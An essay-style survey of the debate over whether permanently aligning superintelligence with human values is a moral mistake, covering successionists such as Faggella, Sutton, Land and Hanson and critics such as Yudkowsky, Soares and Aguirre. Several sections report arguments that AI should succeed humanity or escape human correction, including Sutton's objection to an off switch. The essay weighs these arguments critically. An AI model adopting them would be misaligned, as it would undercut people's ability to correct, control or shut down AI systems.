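# Whether permanently binding superintelligence to human values would be a moral mistake

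## What permanent binding would mean, and how the dispute began

A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) similarly defines it as general intelligence "far beyond human level", where general intelligence is the ability to accomplish virtually any goal, including learning. This definition doesn't specify which goals such a system would pursue. Alignment is the attempt to make an AI pursue the goals or values its makers intend. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes two ways this can fail. The AI may not share human values, or it may follow the intended goal blindly, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a paperclip-making AI that uses up the Earth's resources, people included, to make more paperclips.

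Most people who worry about superintelligence want it to be aligned if it is built at all. A smaller group of writers, most prominently Daniel Faggella, thinks that permanently binding it to human values would be a moral mistake because doing so would stunt the growth of intelligence and value in the universe. Permanent binding means fixing a superintelligence to human values, or to human control, with no way to revise the arrangement later. The phrase covers several things that can occur separately, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as one.

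### What "binding" can mean

In the plainest sense, binding a superintelligence to human values means fixing what it treats as worth bringing about. "Human values" could mean what people want today, what the AI's owners want, or what people would want if they knew more and thought better (Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition). These targets differ a lot in how much room they leave for moral change.

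In a different sense, binding an AI means that people keep the power to stop it, overrule it or retrain it. An AI could be fully correctable and care only about obeying, or it could have admirable human values and be impossible to switch off. The difference matters most when the makers have got the values slightly wrong, since people can repair the error only if they kept that power.

Either control or values can be made permanent. If people keep the off switch for all time, their control is permanent, but the values that guide them can still change, as human opinion on slavery did. If the makers instead write today's moral opinions into an AI that blocks every later amendment, the values are permanent and nobody is in control. This is value lock-in, a state in which one set of values governs the future and can no longer change, and it is easier to object to than permanent control. Someone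 who objects to permanent control needs a different complaint, probably that the AI might be a being whose own interests count, and that people would be keeping it as a servant forever.

### Four outcomes

Sorting the possible futures by who decides, by which values and with what chance of reversal gives four rough types.

| Outcome | Who decides | By which values | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
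| Permanent binding | People, or an AI that must act on their values | Human values, usually as they stood at the start | No, by definition |
| Revisable alignment | People, helped by an AI that accepts correction | Human values, which people can go on changing | Yes, while they keep the power to correct |
| Handover | AI, because people gave it the power | Usually human values, as a condition of the grant | Only if the terms allow it and the AI keeps to them |
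| Succession | AI, whether or not people agreed | Its own | Almost certainly not |

One can reject permanent binding without wanting succession. Revisable alignment is the obvious position for anyone who objects to permanence but not to human values. Succession is also about as permanent as anything could be, so the objection that binding closes off the future applies equally to succession, unless one already trusts the successor to keep the future open.

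The types overlap. A handover to an AI with fixed human values, on terms nobody can revoke, is also a permanent binding. *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario that ends in a handover, started an argument over such terms. Successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity as the leading form of intelligence would be good or should be welcomed, is also hard to define. The philosopher and critic Émile Torres quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition, on which successionists think AI is "our rightful heir" and that it is wrong even to align it with human values. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the label hides a larger group, who reject succession by alien machines but want posthumans that are transformed people, with minds uploaded to computers or merged with AI. Whether such a future counts as succession depends on whether an uploaded person is still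 one of us, which people in the dispute mostly leave open.

### Heirs, Cosmists and escape

The hope that machines will inherit the world is older than the modern AI industry. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave it its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people already pass much of what they give their children through culture rather than genes, and that machines will eventually carry culture better than bodies can. Intelligent robots will therefore be our descendants in the sense that matters, he thought, and we should feel about them roughly as parents feel about children who outgrow them. Tegmark credits the book with inspiring "a whole generation of digital utopians".

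Children count as heirs because they take something from their parents. Moravec's robots count because they grow out of human culture, but the family image is comforting only if they keep some of that culture. A machine whose only connection to us was that we had built it would not be much like a child.

Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, recast the hope as a political conflict in *The Artilect War* (2005). An "artilect", short for artificial intellect, is his term for a machine with godlike abilities. Cosmists regard building artilects as humanity's highest task, even at some risk to humanity. Terrans want to stop them, by force if necessary. De Garis expected the two camps to fight a war that would kill billions. Both camps assume that nobody could reliably restrain an artilect once it existed. If that is right, the first two rows of the table are empty and the only choice left is whether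 to build one. Alignment researchers fit neither camp because they deny the shared assumption, or at least hope it is false.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", kept the word Cosmism but left out the war. *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) bases its ethics on joy, growth and choice, and the principle of choice leaves room for people who would rather stay as they are. Goertzel also sees limits to growth in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), and writes that any mind balances a drive to keep its own identity against a drive to go beyond what it has been. Too little change leads to stagnation, and too much leads to grandiosity. In the same essay, Goertzel calls the thesis of Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "extremely incorrect", but grants that the industry is proceeding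 without adequate care.

The British philosopher Nick Land is much less gentle. In writings from the 1990s onward, he treats capitalism and computing as a single process by which intelligence is escaping human control, and he welcomes the escape. He also attacks the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in 2012 and which most alignment research assumes. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence could in principle devote itself to making paperclips or to human welfare.

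Land's reply starts from Bostrom's own premise that whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will do better if it survives, gathers resources and becomes smarter. Land concludes that these supposedly secondary drives are the real ones. He argues that a mind that improved itself only to serve some arbitrary fixed goal would lose out to one that pursued improvement for its own sake, and that a mind clever enough to rebuild itself would not leave such a goal unexamined. But the fact that an agent needs intelligence to get what it wants does not show that it will come to want intelligence instead. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to keep wanting them, because it would probably make fewer if it stopped. The argument from competition is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require any mind to change its goals, only that minds pursuing improvement for its own sake win.

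Land's two claims are also in tension as a case against binding. If nobody can tie intelligence to arbitrary goals, permanent binding is futile, and there is little point in calling it a moral mistake.

### Page, Musk and "speciesism"

The dispute reached the people funding AI research at a birthday party in Napa Valley, given by Elon Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley. Tegmark, who was there, dates it to 18 July 2015. After cocktails, Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page began debating the future of AI, and they continued past midnight as more guests gathered around them. Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, that life must become digital to spread through the galaxy, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free rather than trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident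 that digital life would not destroy everything we care about. At times Page called Musk a "specieist", someone who treats certain life forms as inferior merely because they are made of silicon rather than carbon.

Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) give a slightly different account in *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* report that drew on interviews with two of the guests. In their version, Page expected people to merge with machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. Musk replied that if that happened, the machines would destroy humanity. He later called the "specieist" insult "the last straw".

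Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk gives a third version. According to Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, Isaacson places the fight at a birthday party in 2013, shortly before Musk tried to dissuade the AI company DeepMind from selling itself to Google. Another summary of the book, Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, takes its headline from Musk's retort. But *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, quotes a news report that dates the same retort to 2015. Perhaps the two men had the argument more than once, since Musk has also described talking to Page about AI safety late into the night at Page's house. 2015 is the better date for the exchange that people now cite, because Tegmark gives the day and the *Times* reporters agree on the month.

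In April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the company exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle at the company and was nursing "sour grapes". Their argument addresses why Musk sued and does not dispute the story about the party. Metz and colleagues add another motive for founding OpenAI, which was anger at having lost DeepMind to Google.

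Philosophically, Page and Musk were answering different questions. Speciesism is giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species, and Page's charge extends the idea to digital minds. The charge is fair against anyone who would discount such a mind for what it is made of. Musk, at least in Tegmark's account, was asking whether the things people care about would survive, and someone who gives every digital mind its full moral due can still want an answer to that. The charge also applies only if the machines have interests, and over dinner that evening Page had dismissed the question of whether they would be conscious as a red herring. Tegmark lists Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), among the other defenders of Page's general view.

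### Musk and the bootloader

Musk's own position, or at least his tone, has since changed. On 3 August 2014, in a post reprinted in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts up, after which its work is over. In April 2025 Musk repeated the prediction without saying that he hoped it was wrong or that it was unfortunate.

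Then, on 5 October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace people with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI read it as a claim that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) was more cautious, and noted that Musk still warned of AI's dangers. The post supports the alarmed reading but does not quite require it, because it describes the spread of superintelligence as a success for humanity and leaves out what happens to humanity afterwards.

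Musk recorded an interview with Isaacson in August that aired on 20 October. According to *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji (快科技), Musk found it hard to imagine people controlling digital intelligence a million times greater than all biological intelligence, and compared this to chimpanzees giving orders to humans. He hoped that a truth-seeking and curious AI would prefer to see humanity continue.

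Two Chinese accounts of a podcast released on 1 December differ in emphasis. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited translation on the business site Huxiu, Musk allows that people may be only the boot program but stays on the human team, and suggests that AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. In 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), published by the news portal Phoenix, he refuses to reduce people to a bootloader at all. He argues on engineering grounds that digital superintelligence has not yet proved reliable, whereas people have, so civilisation should keep people as a safety net. In both accounts, Musk has largely given up on human control but still wants the machines' goals to favour people. This is closer to handover than to succession, although in Musk's version nobody would have decided to hand over control.

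## The case against permanent human-value alignment

Daniel Faggella, who works in AI market research and hosts the podcast The Trajectory, asks what a machine would have to be like before people ought to be glad to give way to it. Musk, by contrast, wants the machines to keep people around. In *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, an interview with the philosopher Peter Singer, Faggella describes the show's Worthy Successor series as a search for the posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future. His case against permanent binding is probably the most developed, and it is mostly about what would be good, while several other arguments in this camp are mainly predictions.

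### Faggella's argument

Faggella's central idea, set out in the essay *A Worthy Successor: The Purpose of AGI*, is a worthy successor, a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". WIRED quoted this wording, and the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted it.

Such a being would have more *potentia*, a word Faggella takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that everything strives to persist. Faggella uses it to mean all the powers by which a living thing keeps itself going, including shells, eyesight, language, love and mathematics. A person has far more of it than a sea snail. Cosmic alignment means aiming AI at the growth of life, mind and value in general, not at human interests. Faggella compares humanity to a torch and life to its flame, and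 argues that what matters is keeping the flame burning.

Put as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. What makes a being valuable is what it can experience and do, whatever its species.
2. These powers grew over evolutionary time, and new kinds of value, such as friendship and music, came with them.
3. Much greater minds than ours are possible, and they could reach goods that no person can imagine.
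4. Humanity cannot stay as it is for ever. It will turn into something else or die out.
5. So what matters most in the long run is whether life's powers go on growing in whatever comes next.
6. An AI permanently held to human values would pursue only the goods that people can recognise, and growth would stall not far above the human level.
7. Permanent binding would therefore be a moral mistake, and the proper purpose of AGI is to produce a worthy successor.

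The claims that greater minds are possible and that humanity won't last in its present form are fairly safe predictions over millions of years. David Shapiro, a writer on AI who once opposed permanent alignment but no longer does, still finds them compelling. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) uses Tegmark's division of life into three stages. Genes fix nearly everything about Life 1.0, such as trees and insects. People are Life 2.0, because they can learn. Life 3.0 could redesign its body as well as its mind, and Shapiro sees no scientific reason why people must always be superior to it. But "superior" here means more capable and more changeable, which doesn't imply greater worth without a further claim about value. Faggella's claim is that value increases as powers grow.

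That is the step most open to doubt. A swarm of self-copying machines that had consumed a galaxy would be extremely good at persisting, but it might contain nobody for whom anything went well. Faggella avoids this result by requiring a successor to be conscious. But if consciousness is a separate requirement, potentia can't be the only measure of value, and someone has to say which experiences are worth having.

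He would probably answer with the example of snails. If snails had been able to fix the future to snail values, there would have been no music, and people who fix it to human values are in the same position without knowing it. This is a pretty good argument against fixing today's values forever, but a weaker one for a successor with quite different values, because the judgement that things went well after the snails comes from humans, who like music. Nothing in the story suggests that people would approve of what comes next, or that anybody ought to.

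The claim that growth would stall also has a gap. Human values already include curiosity and a taste for novelty, and people who could revise an AI's values might change them a great deal. Faggella would probably reply that the people in charge will keep choosing whatever suits people, so growth would eventually stall anyway. That prediction about human politics might be right, but it isn't part of the moral argument. Without it, the argument counts only against making the alignment permanent.

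### Who would count as worthy, and what would happen to people

Faggella now bases worthiness on two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis, which he discussed with the journalist Robert Wright in January 2026 in Wright's *AI After Us*. Biologists use "autopoiesis" for a system that produces and maintains itself. Faggella extends the term to cover a mind that keeps creating new powers and exploring new kinds of value. An AI without consciousness might spread everywhere without benefiting anyone, and a conscious AI without autopoiesis might settle permanently into one pleasant state.

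Neither trait is kindness to human beings, and Faggella doesn't make human survival a lasting condition of worthiness. He hopes that the transition will go well for people now alive, and that some of them will merge with machines or upload their minds, but he doubts that a much greater mind would organise the world around us for ever. Émile Torres's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) compares the wish for a superior digital species with twentieth-century eugenics, which ranked groups of people. The comparison is unfair to anyone who only hopes that better minds will one day exist, but it is much fairer to anyone who would let those minds dispose of lesser ones. Faggella hopes that humans will be treated well, but a critic would want a guarantee. He could reply that no arrangement can guarantee human survival, which is true, but the risk could still be higher under some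 arrangements than others.

Faggella is more cautious about timing than his conclusion might suggest. He thinks the present race between companies is reckless because it is likely to produce whatever works soonest, which might well be an unconscious optimiser. He wants international coordination first, to slow the race and settle what kind of successor is worth building. In *Potentia and Potestas: Achieving The Goldilocks Zone of AGI Governance*, he contrasts potentia with *potestas*, Spinoza's word for authority over others. He argues that the race will continue if there is too little authority, but that a regime with too much could permanently hold back intelligence.

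This caution is sensible, but it complicates Faggella's argument. Nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness, and an AI trained on human writing can describe an inner life whether or not it has one. If people can't tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one, they have a strong reason to keep the power to correct AI until they can. Faggella could accept that, since he objects to keeping this power permanently.

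Faggella has taken the idea to people who build AI and make policy. He held his first symposium on it in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, and WIRED covered it in June 2025. He told WIRED that the event was about a posthuman transition, not "AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". A second, invitation-only symposium followed in September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, published in May 2026, opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, telling the guests that AI could be "just a tool for us". Faggella called Carson brave and said that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

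The invited guests' views are poor evidence of what AI researchers think in general. The exchange does show how easily people reduce the options to two, superintelligence as a permanent tool or as humanity's successor, and leave out alignment that can be revised later.

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argues that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable. He gave a talk called *AI Succession* in 2023 and put the argument most compactly to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He says that no government or organisation speaks for humanity, and that there is no global consensus on how to run the world. Researchers, he argues, will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, so superintelligence will follow. He concludes that succession is inevitable because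 the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

All four steps are predictions. The last is the weakest, since the cleverest people are rarely in charge, and a physicist may work her whole life for less clever managers. Sutton could answer that differences between people are tiny and that he means large gaps over long periods, as between humans and chimpanzees. That argument is stronger, although chimpanzees didn't design humans or choose what humans would want. The step about consensus also has a weakness, because governments can restrain a technology without agreeing on how to run the world, as they have done imperfectly with nuclear weapons.

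If all four premises hold, they show only that succession is inevitable. Death is inevitable too, and few people conclude that they should hasten it. The conclusion also leaves open what the successors will value, because an AI that cares about people could gain power just as surely as one that doesn't. And since Sutton counts augmented people as successors, even someone who wants humanity to continue could accept the conclusion.

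Sutton argues that this change is welcome as well as inevitable, partly by dividing the history of the universe into four great transitions: dust to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life to designed things. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the minds they design, and Sutton thinks we should be proud to bring about the last transition. But a stage isn't better because it comes later. Most physicists expect the stars to burn out eventually, and that wouldn't be an improvement just because it came last.

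Sutton's other argument is that AIs are our offspring. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an essay that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpted in 2025, that parents wouldn't want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most wouldn't, but parents do spend close to twenty years passing on values, and they can rely on a child's having roughly human feelings. Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that people might reasonably try to give AIs good general principles, as they do with children, and that change should be voluntary where possible. But he also said that we can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring or as strangers. If so, their being our offspring can't be a fact that gives us a reason to welcome them.

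When the *Journal* asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that the light of humanity, meaning our understanding and consciousness, "can go on without meat humans". Few opponents of succession think DNA is sacred. But if what matters is that our understanding and consciousness go on, as the second answer suggests, then it matters a lot what the successors are like, and alignment is one way to make sure of it. Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, told Jacobin that Page and Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he would make this a crime.

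*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a post that circulated on the forum LessWrong, offers a psychological explanation of why views like Sutton's catch on. It argues that people are uncomfortable working on, or simply living with, a technology that might end humanity, and that ideas that present that end as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieve the discomfort. Such ideas should therefore spread whether or not they are true. Sutton's argument presents humanity's end in all three ways. This explanation is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't refute any step, and the belief that people will stay in control is comforting too.

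### Thermodynamics and the move to space

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped start in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. Its founding notes draw on the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. On this account, life is one such arrangement, and a technological civilisation is another that uses more energy. In the notes, the movement urges people to go along with this tendency towards larger and smarter civilisations, and it professes no particular loyalty to biology.

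England's proposal is a scientific hypothesis, so it can't establish the value claim that people should go along with the tendency it describes. If the tendency is a law, nobody can disobey it, and banning AI complies with it as fully as building AI does. If it is only a tendency, people need a separate reason to help it. Verdon answers that cultures that seek growth will outlast those that don't. This is close to Nick Land's argument from competition, and it is again a forecast of which cultures will survive, not a value claim.

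Some defenders of succession reject the goal of maximising a physical quantity. One reader who replied to *Alignment and succession*, a LessWrong critique of succession, agreed that anyone whose formula ranks a uniform cloud of gas highest should distrust the formula. The reader defended a more modest version by comparison with forests. One can be delighted by a better forest, and gladly see it replace some poorer ones, without wanting it to replace every forest on Earth, because variety also has value. On this view, each particular replacement needs its own defence, and the argument does not support replacing everybody.

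Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for early work on neural networks, mainly offers a forecast. He expects advanced AIs to leave for space because most resources are there; Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He also expects them to be interested mostly in one another, as people are in people and ants in ants, and to pay attention to us for a while because we are part of their origins. The reassurance comes from this forecast, though he also finds the prospect beautiful and regards humanity as a step towards greater complexity in the universe.

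Most sunlight misses Earth, but that is less reassuring than it seems, because a project to collect all of it would still leave Earth dark. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the point in 2024 with the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault. A share of Arnault's fortune equivalent to Earth's share of sunlight would be about $77, yet he doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks. Schmidhuber might answer that AIs would protect the biosphere out of scientific curiosity. That answer makes an unstated assumption about the AIs' values, and it leaves people's safety dependent on what the AIs happen to find interesting.

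### Hanson on drift and partiality

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* and *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear*, both from 2023, that people would dread most of what they dread in AI in any distant future, if they considered that future honestly. His argument doesn't depend on AIs being better than us.

Values already drift from one generation to the next. A medieval peasant would find much of modern life godless and shameful, and a forager from ten thousand years ago might find it close to slavery. Hardly anyone now wishes that these ancestors had been able to make their values permanent. The drift would continue without AI, and once people can edit genes or run minds on computers, it could take human values as far from ours as people fear machine values would be. Our biological descendants would also take power from us, as every generation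 does from the one before.

Like Moravec, Hanson counts AIs among our descendants. People design them to fill roles in human society and train them on human writing, so they start out with much of our culture. Some fears about AIs apply equally to our great-great-grandchildren. The rest come largely from AIs being a different kind of thing from us, and Hanson calls fear on this basis partiality. He thinks evolution made people wary of outsiders to help them against rival groups living at the same time, and that this wariness misfires when people apply it to their own successors.

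The argument includes two predictions, that values will drift anyway and that AIs will inherit much of our culture. It also includes the value claim that partiality towards biological descendants over artificial ones deserves little weight.

Hanson's comparison is weakest where it treats all drift as the same kind of thing. Peasants and programmers disagree about God and marriage, but they have nearly the same brain. Both feel pain, get bored and love their children. Human culture has changed within those limits, but an AI need not have them. Hanson replies that the limits are temporary, since descendants who can redesign their brains will eventually escape them. He is probably right about the long run, but someone can object to redesigning human brains as well as to AI drift. Hanson would then say that the objection is really to the future, and that stopping such changes would take a world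 government strong enough to freeze culture, which he fears more than the drift.

Power might also pass to superintelligence faster than it passes between human generations. Older generations mostly hand over power by ageing and dying, and their children rarely kill them to speed this up. Superintelligence might arrive within the lifetime of people now in middle age, who can want to go on living without being prejudiced against AIs. Hanson gave an answer to this in a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law To Values*. Retired people keep their savings while living among younger people with different values, because property law protects everyone. He would rather share a legal system with AIs than try to make them share his values. He thinks AIs would need property and contracts to deal with one another, and that robbing one class of owners would frighten the rest.

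This is a serious answer, but it depends on the AIs continuing to need the same law that protects people. They might instead respect one another's property but not people's, as many settlers did when they broke treaties with indigenous peoples.

Hanson has since complicated his case by warning, in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), that modern culture is drifting in maladaptive directions, with falling birth rates as the plainest sign, and that more fertile and insular groups may end up replacing it. He judges drift by whether a culture can survive and grow, not by whether it stays faithful to its ancestors. That standard is much more favorable to AIs than most people's would be, and someone who doesn't share it has less reason to regard their attachment to human values as mere partiality.

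### Bostrom's cosmic host

In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Nick Bostrom defends a milder claim, that insisting on our own norms at all costs may be arrogant and unwise. He doesn't argue that AI should replace people or that human values are worthless.

The argument begins with a possible "cosmic host", the being or set of beings with the dominant influence at the largest scale, including any other universes. It could consist of ancient civilisations, superintelligences, whoever is running our world if it is a simulation, or a god. Bostrom thinks some kind of host probably exists, because there are so many separate ways one could. Its members may have settled on norms for getting along, as countries have, and may care what happens even in regions they can't reach.

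If so, people could have a prudential reason to respect the norms, since the host may treat them or their AI based on whether they do. They could also have moral reasons, just as a traveller who shares a sleeping compartment with people who want the window open should perhaps leave it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. And if there are moral truths to discover, it would be odd for one young species to be the best judge of them. Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence people build should be a good cosmic citizen, cooperative and modest about its claims, with some room to pursue its makers' purposes.

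The obvious problem is that nobody knows what the norms are. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 LessWrong post, divides the argument into steps, one of which is that a superintelligence could discover the host's preferences. The practical conclusion requires every step to hold. If an argument had five independent steps, each with a 70% chance of holding, all five would hold only about 17% of the time. Bostrom partly answers this by suggesting that people can ask how things would look to a disinterested observer, and can preserve resources and options until they, or their AI, know more. This amounts to advice against locking anything in. He also worries that AI could soon make a permanent, global lock-in feasible, for instance by automatically suppressing dissent.

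Bostrom says that people shouldn't pick whichever way of weighing interests appeals to them and insist on it no matter what, and he suspects that a "hard maximizing mindset" could itself be a fault. This advice applies to successionists as well, because someone who would impose the growth of potentia on the whole cosmos is also insisting on a norm that originated on Earth.

Respect for a host doesn't clearly count against aligning AI with people either. Bostrom notes that human values take few resources to satisfy: most people would much prefer a certainty of one galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI with tastes like that would make a better neighbour than one that wants everything, so the host might prefer that people solve alignment. But it might prefer that they fail if most of its members came from failed alignment themselves and such failures tend to produce AIs with the same goal.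 Bostrom leaves open which is more likely. He is somewhat more confident that the host would dislike delays that raise the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. By that standard, a leading developer's six-month pause to check its safety measures does less harm than a six-month global ban, because competitors will soon catch up with the developer, while support for a ban may become entrenched.

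## The case for keeping human values as the target

Bostrom's good cosmic citizen could still serve human purposes, and many people who want AI to keep human values hope for something like that. Alignment researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky mostly defend keeping human values by predicting that a future without them would contain almost nothing good. Others argue that humanity would be justified in refusing to be replaced, however good the replacement. A wonderful successor without human values would disprove Yudkowsky's prediction but not this second argument.

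### Fragility of value

Fragility of value is the claim that a future shaped by goals slightly different from ours could lose nearly everything of worth. In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, our wish not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find the best experience and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. Most people would consider that a waste of the universe, even though each replay would be excellent.

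Yudkowsky gives two similar cases. One mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, and doesn't care whether it has. Another makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so there is nobody to enjoy them. He admits he isn't sure the second mind is possible. The Alignment Forum's entry on *complexity of value* uses the analogy of a friend's phone number, where dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

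Whether losing one human value would ruin the future depends on how values combine. If they add up, a future missing one of ten equally important goods keeps nine-tenths of its worth, but if they multiply, it keeps none. Multiplying seems right for consciousness, since it's hard to see what a discovery is worth if nobody ever experiences anything. Losing humour seems to remove only part of the total. Yudkowsky allows for this, because he claims only that several single losses would each destroy the future's worth, not that every loss would.

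Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence without boredom would have no standard by which to judge endless repetition pointless. He also does not expect every successful mind to develop boredom because it is useful, since an efficient agent explores only as long as exploring improves its results, then sticks with the best option it has found. He regards the human desire for some novelty for its own sake as an accident of evolution.

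Yudkowsky would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who pursue pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, so long as their goals descend from human morals and "metamorals", the standards by which people revise their morals. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities he would put first, and adds that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only those three. Faggella's worthy successor has consciousness and a drive to keep exploring, which is close to two of the three, but it need not have sympathy.

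### Soares on caring about all minds

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that caring about all minds is itself a human value, and that an AI won't acquire it just by being clever. Someone who finds human values parochial might prefer to aim at the good of every mind, human or not, and Soares likes that aim. He thinks machines can be people, and he wants humanity to build and befriend minds with desires quite unlike ours.

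Soares imagines meeting intelligent ant-people who would gladly kill us and lay eggs in our corpses, and who trade with us only because we are well defended. People might still find them charming and wish them well, and the ants would fully understand this but feel nothing in return. If the ants were about to wipe out a weaker species, Soares would want us to bargain for that species' safety. He doesn't think being cosmopolitan means averaging our compassion with the ants' lack of it.

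Soares suspects that human concern for strangers came from unusual circumstances. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families, couldn't calculate exactly when kindness would benefit them, and developed too fast for natural selection to remove the kindness that didn't. AI developers instead select for performance on tasks, which could easily produce a different result. That is a good reason not to expect AI to be kind by default. It doesn't show that developers can't instil kindness, and an AI trained on human writing at least encounters the idea constantly. Whether Soares's pessimism is justified depends on how often a system can understand kindness without caring about it.

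To show how much is at stake, Soares sorted possible futures on a scale and gave rough odds, which he called unstable and off the cuff. The first column of numbers below converts his odds for a world in which people never build superintelligence and nobody else takes over. The last column also assumes that people never build it, but adds competitors elsewhere in the universe. In that case, he gives people a 20% chance of keeping control of our part of the universe, evolved aliens a 50% chance of taking it, and misaligned AI built by aliens a 30% chance.

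| Outcome | Roughly what it means | Unaided people keep control | Allowing for aliens and their AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | At least as good as glorious, merely human civilisations everywhere | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as lives like a fairly happy person's in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious "meh" | Much experience, no worse than an empty universe | 7% | 15% |
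| Unconscious "meh" | Little or no experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The last column also gives a rough idea of what Soares expects from aliens alone. He thinks misaligned AI would by default turn everything into something like tiny molecular squiggles, so nearly all of its 30% belongs in the unconscious row. Removing that and the people's share leaves alien rule with about a 40% chance of a pretty good future and only a few per cent of either utopia. So he expects aliens to do much worse than people, and misaligned AI much worse than aliens. He expects a superintelligence that shared our ideals to do far better than any of the three, and thinks giving up on superintelligence for ever would be a terrible loss.

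This ranking depends heavily on consciousness. Soares is about 90% confident that if people made hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He thinks human consciousness arose from a quirk that other ways of building a mind probably wouldn't reproduce, but he doesn't explain the theory behind this view. A reader who thinks most kinds of advanced intelligence come with consciousness should be much less pessimistic about misaligned AI, though a future with conscious beings could still be miserable.

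Soares also warns against rushing to decide which minds matter while our understanding is so poor. He wants human values to mature, so his position supports starting from them but does little to support freezing them.

### The right to refuse

Even if Soares is wrong, and the AIs would be conscious, kind and happier than we are, people could still object that they are entitled to decide whether to be replaced. A homeowner can likewise refuse to sell to a family that would enjoy the house more.

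The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that humanity should close the "gates" to smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI and build powerful tools instead. He thinks the main danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An AI that designs proteins brilliantly but can do nothing else is still a tool. To keep the gates closed, he wants governments to cap the computation any one system may use at 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for running. He points out that governments have already set limits on nuclear weapons and human bioengineering.

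Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark co-founded. The website for his essay *Keep the Future Human* states the principle: "We must not build AI to replace humans." Much of his argument is about danger, including the claim in a later essay that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built them. He also objects, on grounds of self-government, to the story that superintelligence is inevitable, which he says leaves people feeling powerless and unable to see that they have alternatives. Sutton's claim that nobody speaks for humanity supports the case for self-government, since it implies that no company can accept replacement on humanity's behalf.

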